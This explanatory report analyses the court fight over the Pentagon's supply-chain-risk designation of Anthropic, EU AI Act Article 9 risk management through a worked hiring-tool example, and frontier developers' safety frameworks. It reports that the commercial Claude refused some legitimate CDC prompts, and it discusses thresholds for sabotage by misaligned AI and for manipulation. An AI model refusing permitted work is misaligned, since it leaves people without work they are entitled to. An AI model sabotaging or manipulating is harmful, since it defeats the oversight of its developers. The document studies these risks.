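Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot do this, which the government did not rebut. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

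The government then conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it, partly because of what it had said in the press. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The law allows a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no record of which ones the Pentagon had considered. The judge set aside the designation and also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, the latter two according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

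The other designation stayed in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

In September the majority upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked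 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no "kill switch" for deployed models, but did not consider this decisive, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas also considered it reasonable for Hegseth to make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

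### The same incidents, read differently

Both courts discussed an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's role in a past military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. The D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the Pentagon reasonably unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Lin, however, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

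The refusals also provide little evidence about Claude Gov, because they came from the commercial version of Claude, which has more trained restrictions. In the incident Lin examined, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The incident does show that trained restrictions can obstruct legitimate government work.

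The courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", which an honest supplier may not be. The other statute refers more broadly to a "person", which certainly includes such a supplier. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252, so both courts could be right about what the two statutes mean.

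Lin and the appeals court disagreed about free speech, and the laws do not explain why. Lin relied on Hegseth's announcement, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance". The appeals court found no evidence that Anthropic's views caused its exclusion, since the company had also refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

Lin, however, was judging a broader set of actions. A refused contract term can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why a firm that sews army uniforms should be barred from using it for its accounts, as Hegseth's order implied. The D.C. Circuit did not have to decide whether that order was lawful, so it could more easily view the case as an ordinary procurement dispute.

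### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of "manipulate". The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the 2018 law, and Henderson argued that it must refer to similarly hostile and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, adds that Henderson found support in the law's legislative history. The majority relied on the word's ordinary meaning, which includes skilfully arranging or controlling something. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements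 point the other way.

The dissent seems more persuasive, mainly because the majority's reading is so broad. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, almost any of them could meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and the Secretary would have wide discretion to choose which to exclude. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

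The majority's partial answer is that the Secretary must still find an exclusion necessary for national security and milder measures not reasonably available. But courts defer heavily to such findings, and here the majority accepted that ending the relationship entirely was simpler than looking for alternatives.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that the company received less procedural protection than groups the government accuses of foreign terrorism. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed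 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon and its contractors have to keep Claude out of the department's systems, while Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans.

### Elected control and the right to refuse

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that a military has to know its tools will work. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model shuts down and causes an operation to fail. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered an exception to one of its bans if officials called the company in real time for permission. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but it looked to the Pentagon like a veto, and few commanders would accept a weapon that required such permission.

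Another argument for letting the government decide is that it answers to voters, who can remove a president but not the management of an AI company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

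Anthropic defends its two bans on different grounds. For autonomous weapons, it relies mainly on its knowledge of how its models fail. Its contract would have prohibited this use even if the Pentagon had been satisfied by its own tests. That goes further than a manufacturer warning of a fault in its product, which claims no authority over the war. This ban could also lapse, because better models may remove the reason for it.

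Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would still apply if the technology improved, because Anthropic objects to what a reliable system could do to people's rights. US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people against this. If they are right, a promise to obey the law offers little protection in the area that most concerned Anthropic. Someone who thinks elected officials should decide these questions could fairly reply that Congress should change the law, and that a single supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

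Both sides accept that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, but what else it may do is a harder question. It has a good reason to exclude a supplier from its contractors' military software too, because otherwise it could end up depending on that supplier again through another company's product. That reason does not apply to contractors' private business or to civilian agencies. Soon after Hegseth's announcement, Lawfare, a website on national security law, similarly concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allowed, though it accepted that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's reliability.

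### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract language it published allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That limit depends on government rules, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its policy. In early March, after criticism, the parties added a term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

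OpenAI also kept some technical control, because its models run in the cloud with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff can monitor how they perform. In an internal memo, Amodei, who leads a competitor, dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater". OpenAI's arrangement may in practice make it better able to notice a prohibited use than Anthropic was with Claude Gov, but the wording of OpenAI's restrictions leaves it less to enforce.

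Google's Gemini had been available on GenAI.mil since December 2025. According to press reports in April 2026, Google agreed to allow its models to be used on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. xAI had reportedly accepted a lawful-use standard in February. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief in support of Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

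Under such terms, the main safeguard is the Pentagon's own oversight. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. As Bot Mutiny notes, the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions by February 2026, the month it demanded that Anthropic drop its bans.

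## How does risk management run from design to retirement?

When a contract allows every lawful use, as the Pentagon's newer ones do, preventing harm depends on how well the supplier and the customer manage risk. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of civilian systems on the Act's high-risk list to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. This duty does not apply yet. The 2026 omnibus postponed it but did not change its wording, as the European Commission's *Article 9* shows.

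Article 9 sets out four steps. First, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. Third, it evaluates any other risks that appear in post-market data. Fourth, it adopts measures against the risks it has found.

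The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information. The software firm that sells its hiring tool to a supermarket chain, for instance, has to deal with a model that misreads foreign qualifications, but not with a store manager's bias against older workers that would lead him to reject them even without the software.

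### Design

The firm's first plan includes a feature that infers from a video interview how enthusiastic an applicant feels. The EU bans emotion inference in recruitment, so the firm drops the feature without testing it. The rest of the tool, which ranks applicants by their CVs and written answers, is lawful but high-risk.

For that part, the firm has to work out how harm could occur. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies, distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. In this case, the hazard might be old records from managers who hired few people from ethnic minorities. In the risk scenario, the model learns to rank CVs higher when they resemble those of past recruits. The situation becomes hazardous when a busy manager relies on the ranking, and the harm is that a qualified person never gets an interview.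 Separating these helps the firm identify several points where it can intervene, for instance by changing the data or what the manager sees.

The firm also has to consider misuse, such as a manager who rejects the bottom half of the list without reading it. CEN-CENELEC's draft counts both deliberate and accidental misuse, so the firm can't ignore managers who knowingly disregard the instructions. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18. Supermarkets often hire 16-year-olds, and a tool that rewards years of experience would rank them near the bottom.

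Article 9 sets an order of preference for the measures:

1. **Change the design.** The provider eliminates or reduces the risk as far as technically feasible. The firm could stop the model from using postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.
2. **Control what remains.** If the model can't read a CV properly, the tool could send it to a person instead of giving it a low score.
3. **Inform and train the user.** The instructions could warn that nobody has tested the tool on applicants for management jobs.

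The order makes sense because a design change works in every store, while a warning works only if the manager reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. But "technically feasible" sets no limit on cost, so taken literally it could force the firm to rebuild its model for a tiny gain. Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures, which probably rules out the most extreme reading.

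Measures can also conflict. Deleting all information about applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but prevents the firm from checking whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently. The European Parliament and Council address this in a new Article 4a, which lets providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

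### Testing against a floor set in advance

Before release, the firm has to test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already defined. Otherwise, it could see the results first and then choose whichever measure makes the tool look good.

The firm decides to divide the rate at which the tool recommends minority applicants for interview by the rate for majority applicants, and sets a floor of 0.80 for the result. It took this number from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US federal guidelines of 1978, as the Act does not specify one. A result above the floor would not prove that the tool complies with European discrimination law, which has no equivalent cut-off.

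The firm tests 1,000 applicants from each group. The tool recommends 30% of majority applicants and 25.2% of minority applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. That looks like a pass, but another sample of applicants would have produced a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − 0.252) / (1,000 × 0.252) + (1 − 0.30) / (1,000 × 0.30)] ≈ 0.073.

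The logarithm of 0.84 is about −0.174. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.97. The test doesn't establish whether the tool meets the floor, because the result is compatible both with a tool well below it and with one that treats the groups almost equally.

With 10,000 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.80 to 0.88. Its lower end is 0.803, so the tool passes, though narrowly, even if the firm requires the whole interval to be above the floor. The firm should decide before the test whether to apply the floor to the ratio or to the lower end of the interval, because with 1,000 applicants per group that choice determines whether the tool passes.

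A small firm may struggle to find 20,000 suitable applications, and it may never have enough from some groups, such as applicants with a particular disability. It could also submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. This usually takes far fewer cases, but it measures only the effect of the name and would miss a bias against people who went to certain schools.

The ratio is also a limited measure, because a tool that picked minority applicants at random could achieve a perfect ratio and still reject the best of them. The firm therefore needs a second test, such as measuring how often the tool rejects applicants whom experienced recruiters consider suitable. Article 9 also allows testing in real-world conditions, which could mean a trial in a few stores.

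### Judging the risk that remains

Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Checking only individual hazards could miss harms that add up. An applicant who is over 50, has a foreign diploma and took three years off to care for a parent might drop a few places in the ranking for each. Each drop may seem tolerable, but together they could keep the applicant from getting an interview.

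The provider itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Recital 65 of the EU AI Act, providers should document and explain their choice of measures and, "when relevant", involve experts and outside stakeholders. For a hiring tool, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so it can put the tool on sale without any outsider agreeing with its judgement. An authority can challenge that judgement later, after people have already applied for jobs through the tool.

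### Monitoring after release

Once the supermarkets start using the tool, the firm needs a post-market monitoring system. Article 72, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires the system to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, so the firm cannot just wait for complaints. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Commission's *Recital 155* adds that it should, where relevant, cover interactions with other AI systems, which for the hiring tool might include chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

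Suppose that after 18 months the ratio has fallen from 0.84 to 0.74. The tool now recommends 30% of majority applicants and 22.2% of minority applicants. Nobody has changed the model, but the supermarket has opened stores in a city where many minority applicants have worked in family shops, and the model gives more credit for jobs at large chains. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the 95% interval is about 0.69 to 0.79, entirely below the floor, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

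The firm reopens its risk assessment. It stops the ranking in the new stores, finds the cause, changes how the model scores experience and repeats the original tests. It also asks why it missed the problem in the first assessment. The old records came almost entirely from cities where most applicants had worked for chains, which suggests that the firm should look for other kinds of experience missing from the data.

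Checking too often can create false alarms. If the true ratio stayed at 0.84 and the firm calculated it every month from 200 applicants per group, the calculated ratio would fall below 0.80 in more than a third of months by chance. The firm could pool several months of data before it reacts, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem. The firm has to decide how to make this trade-off in the monitoring plan.

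### What restarts the process

Drift, a serious incident, or any change to the tool or to what people use it for is a reason to start again. The heaviest legal consequences follow from a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the firm replaced the language model that reads the CVs without having planned for this, it would probably have to repeat the assessment, but it would not have to do so for correcting a spelling mistake on a menu.

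A customer can also make such a change. If the supermarket retrained the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, it would become the provider of the altered system and take on the duties in Article 9. Under the omnibus, the original firm would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing.

A provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. For example, a company that sells a general document summariser can avoid them by stating that customers must not convert it for hiring. In this case, the prohibited-use clause determines who has to manage the risk, and a customer who ignores the clause must manage that risk with less help.

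### Serious incidents and the supermarket's part

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, a hiring tool is most likely to cause a breach of rights. If an update made the tool reject everyone who mentioned needing a wheelchair ramp, the firm would almost certainly have to report a serious incident.

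The fall to 0.74 is a less clear case. The ratio alone does not prove a breach, because European law sometimes allows an employer to justify a practice that affects groups unequally. But it gives the firm a strong reason to investigate quickly.

The *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring Guide*, from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, says providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the case is widespread or especially severe. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

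As the deployer, the supermarket must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell employees' representatives and applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using the tool and alert the provider and the authorities. Freshfields notes that a deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider about a serious incident, and that 24 hours without an answer counts as being unable to reach the provider.

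The firm, as provider, depends on the supermarket for much of its evidence. It can see the ranking but may not know whom the managers interviewed or hired. Article 4a allows the supermarket to use data on ethnicity to look for bias, but does not oblige it to do so. The ban on sharing such data means the supermarket can't send the firm individual records, but it could calculate the selection rates itself and send only those. The firm would be wise to write this into the sales contract, because otherwise it might never learn that the ratio had fallen to 0.74.

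### Who decides what is acceptable?

Organisations outside the EU divide the work in much the same way, and many companies already follow one of their frameworks. The differences are mainly in whose risk counts and who decides how much risk to accept.

| Framework | How it divides the work | Who decides what is acceptable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the AI Act | Identify, evaluate, learn from use, adopt measures | The provider, subject to later challenge by an authority | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
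| Draft European standard | Analyse, evaluate, test, control, judge the overall risk, monitor | The provider, using objective criteria that it must set | Draft |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure, manage | The organisation, within the law | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Set the context, assess, treat, monitor | The organisation, in light of its objectives | Voluntary guidance |
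| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Classify and grade risks, then apply technical and governance measures | Developers assess risks, but the state sets limits | Guidance, alongside binding rules |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Map" means establishing who will use a system and whom it could affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. "Govern" means assigning responsibility, and it runs alongside the other three. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate, but it advises stopping development or use when the risk is unacceptable. The framework is voluntary, though following it may provide a legal defence in Texas.

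ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts the general standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which usually means the organisation's own objectives. A biased ranking that nobody notices hurts applicants but may cost the software firm nothing, so the firm could give it a low priority unless fairness is one of its objectives. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 carefully would avoid this mistake, because its guidance includes considering effects on individuals and society. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* uses ISO/IEC 23894 for the risk analysis step when checking compliance with Article 9.

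CEN-CENELEC's draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" and deals only with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts if it can affect any of these. The draft is closer to the medical device standard ISO 14971 than to ISO 31000. Like ISO 14971, it requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. An annex covers how to set these criteria for interference with fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that covering these rights is new for European standards of this type and creates difficulties for the bodies that assess products.

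A national cybersecurity standards committee released version 2.0 of China's framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework distinguishes risks in the technology itself, risks from its application and wider effects on society. It proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework is not binding, but many generative AI services for the Chinese public need a security assessment and a government filing before launch. The authorities can therefore reject a developer's judgement before release, which the EU will not do for most hiring tools.

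Under all these frameworks, the software firm should notice the fall to 0.74 and respond, but none of them establishes that 0.80 was the right floor. Two competitors could choose floors of 0.70 and 0.90, follow their frameworks faithfully, and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk requirements were due to apply to hiring tools and other listed uses on 2 August 2026. The omnibus delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they did this mainly because the standards were late and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late being set up. They argued that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs without justification.

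Standards matter because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, the software firm has to work out what "acceptable" means, and an authority may disagree. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

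The risk management standard is among those still missing. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and submitted it to the Commission. CEN-CENELEC released a public draft in May 2026, and the German consultation on the national edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ended only on 11 November. The drafters still have to address the comments and get the final text approved, and the duties begin in about a year. Because the new dates are fixed, the firm may have to comply without a finished standard.

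Who writes the standard is also disputed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern is reasonable, because the standard helps companies decide how much discrimination risk to accept, which affects many people who have no part in writing it.

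The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance for companies, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring tools.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the legislators only gave themselves more time. Civil society groups such as EDRi object to the same package because it weakens safeguards. Both could be right about the delay, which leaves applicants unprotected for longer without making the eventual duties much simpler.

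The exemption for older products may matter more than the delay itself. If the firm sells its hiring tool to one customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool afterwards without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Firms therefore have a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes. In the example, correcting the ratio of 0.74 might require such a change, so the law could discourage the repair that Article 9 is supposed to bring about.

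### Are risk scores for rights arbitrary?

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that calculating risk this way depends heavily on choices the Act does not make.

A provider can accurately report the same risk as unlikely or almost certain, depending on what it counts as the event. If the hiring tool misreads one CV in 1,000, the chance of harm to any one applicant is 0.1%. But if 20,000 people apply in a year, the tool will misread about 20 CVs, and at least one error is practically certain.

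Missing data give a provider even more room to understate risk. If it treats events that have never appeared in the records as impossible, it can reduce the estimated risk to zero by keeping poor records. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A milder version is possible with the firm's first test. A cautious firm would assume that the true ratio might be as low as 0.73, while an optimistic one might use the upper end of the interval, 0.97.

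Severity is even harder to estimate because rights have no common unit. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not put a monetary value on the effect on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a third country. But freedom of expression and the rule of law have no obvious monetary value.

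Multiplying severity by probability can then rank harms in an order that depends on the severity scale. For example, a minor harm might have a probability of 10% and a grave one 1%. If the firm scores severity from 1 to 5, the minor harm gets 0.10 and the grave one 0.05, so the minor harm ranks first. If it scores the same two harms from 1 to 100, the minor harm still gets 0.10, but the grave one gets 1.00 and ranks first.

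Gasiola and colleagues think the Act allows a better method, "severity-first". The provider ranks harms by how deeply they interfere with people's rights, without measuring the exact distances between them. It then estimates probabilities for the harms above a certain level of severity. The software firm might rank losing a job opportunity because of one's ethnicity far above dropping from third place to fourth, and spend its budget on testing for the first. Severe harms stay in the analysis even if they are rare. When probabilities are uncertain, Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

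This is a good reply to the objection about false precision, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since the provider still draws the line between severe and minor harms. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers may assign their systems too low a risk level. The Act allows providers of some listed systems to decide that their product poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. They must document that decision and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. A tool that profiles applicants can't use this exemption, so the software firm could only favor itself in smaller choices.

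The objection also has less force against plain measurements. The ratio of 0.74 is useful without anyone converting it into a "discrimination risk of 12 out of 25". The firm can see from it that something has changed, and applicants or an equality body could understand it and argue about it.

### Does the process become paperwork?

Article 9 requires documentation at every stage, but a firm can fill in a risk file without making its product any safer. Michael Power argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations that fear blame concentrate on showing that they followed a procedure and spend less effort on the danger itself. The hiring firm, for example, might keep a complete file of 60 hazards, all rated green, without checking which applicants get interviews.

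The safety file for Boeing's 737 MAX stopped matching the aircraft. In *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019), the journalist Dominic Gates reported that the safety analysis for one of its flight control systems assumed the system could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but the analysis that Boeing had sent to the regulator still gave the old figure. The system later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software was not AI, and the crashes had several causes, but the case shows why a change to a product has to reopen its risk assessment.

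Nobody can yet test whether Article 9 does better, because no provider has had to follow it. Its requirement to set thresholds in advance is probably the best protection against empty paperwork. An inspector can check whether the ratio fell below a floor of 0.80 and whether the firm did anything about it, but can't disprove a statement that the firm "takes fairness seriously."

Amsterdam offers some evidence that such a process can stop a harmful system. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city built a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In 2023, the city tried the revised model on real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch nationals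 and women more often and did no better than the city's caseworkers, so Amsterdam abandoned the project.

Amsterdam would have reached the wrong conclusion from the laboratory tests alone, and it found this out because it kept measuring after the correction. But the city had promised its residents a fair system and had no customers waiting for the product. A software firm that has already sold its tool to 300 supermarkets has much more to lose by switching it off.

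## How do developers of the most capable models assess risk over a model's life?

The software firm knew that its tool would rank job applicants, so it could list the people the tool might harm and test for each harm. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot start from a known use, because customers may use the same model for tasks as different as planning a holiday and debugging malware. Developers of the most capable models therefore start with a possible catastrophe, work out what help someone would need from a model to cause it, and test whether the model can provide that help.

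A science graduate who wanted to make a known pathogen would probably get stuck on practical problems, such as finding out why an experiment failed. Testers can ask the model to solve harmless problems of the same kind. They can also give a laboratory task to two groups of novices and let only one group use the model. If the group with the model gets much further, the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The developer then needs stronger safeguards, even if no customer has asked the model about pathogens.

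This method largely doesn't account for how many people would try to build such a weapon. It also leaves out ordinary harms, so a model that gives millions of people slightly wrong tax advice crosses no threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the usage policy and separate research.

### Three frameworks and their thresholds

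Anthropic's policy has been at version 3.4 since July 2026. OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. All three companies worry about weapons and about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

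| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| When assessment repeats | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | When a new model or update may be much more capable, or the conditions of use change significantly | When a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better |
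| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. The second is that AI is progressing twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects it to. In this second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

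Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, they make a ninefold annual gain. At double the rate, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic compares the new rate with two others, the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

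If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete several ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and have at least one outside expert review its published assessment. The same policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet unilaterally. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

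OpenAI has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

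A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Before releasing such a model widely, the company must strengthen the security of the model's weights and approve a written argument that the model is safe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 update raised the required security for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or other non-state groups. The update also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

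### Are the thresholds too vague?

No single test can measure "substantially" or "severe", so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold contains more numbers than most, but the company revised it in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI doing much of the research does not count as dramatic acceleration if overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing down. This choice is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it means a laboratory could depend heavily on its own models without crossing this part of the threshold.

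Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It defends flexible wording by arguing that the most accurate tests change often, and that a fixed list may miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early. Earlier versions of its policy listed controls for future models, but Anthropic came to consider those lists too rigid.

A developer can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Acting early is a good way to handle a vague threshold, although the developer still decides how close the model is to it.

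### Forecasts and tests before a model is finished

Before training begins, a developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model passing its tests would stay below the threshold even after a large increase in scale. When the company reviewed the policy's first year in 2024, it found that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It also concluded that forecasting methods could not support confident predictions, and it replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

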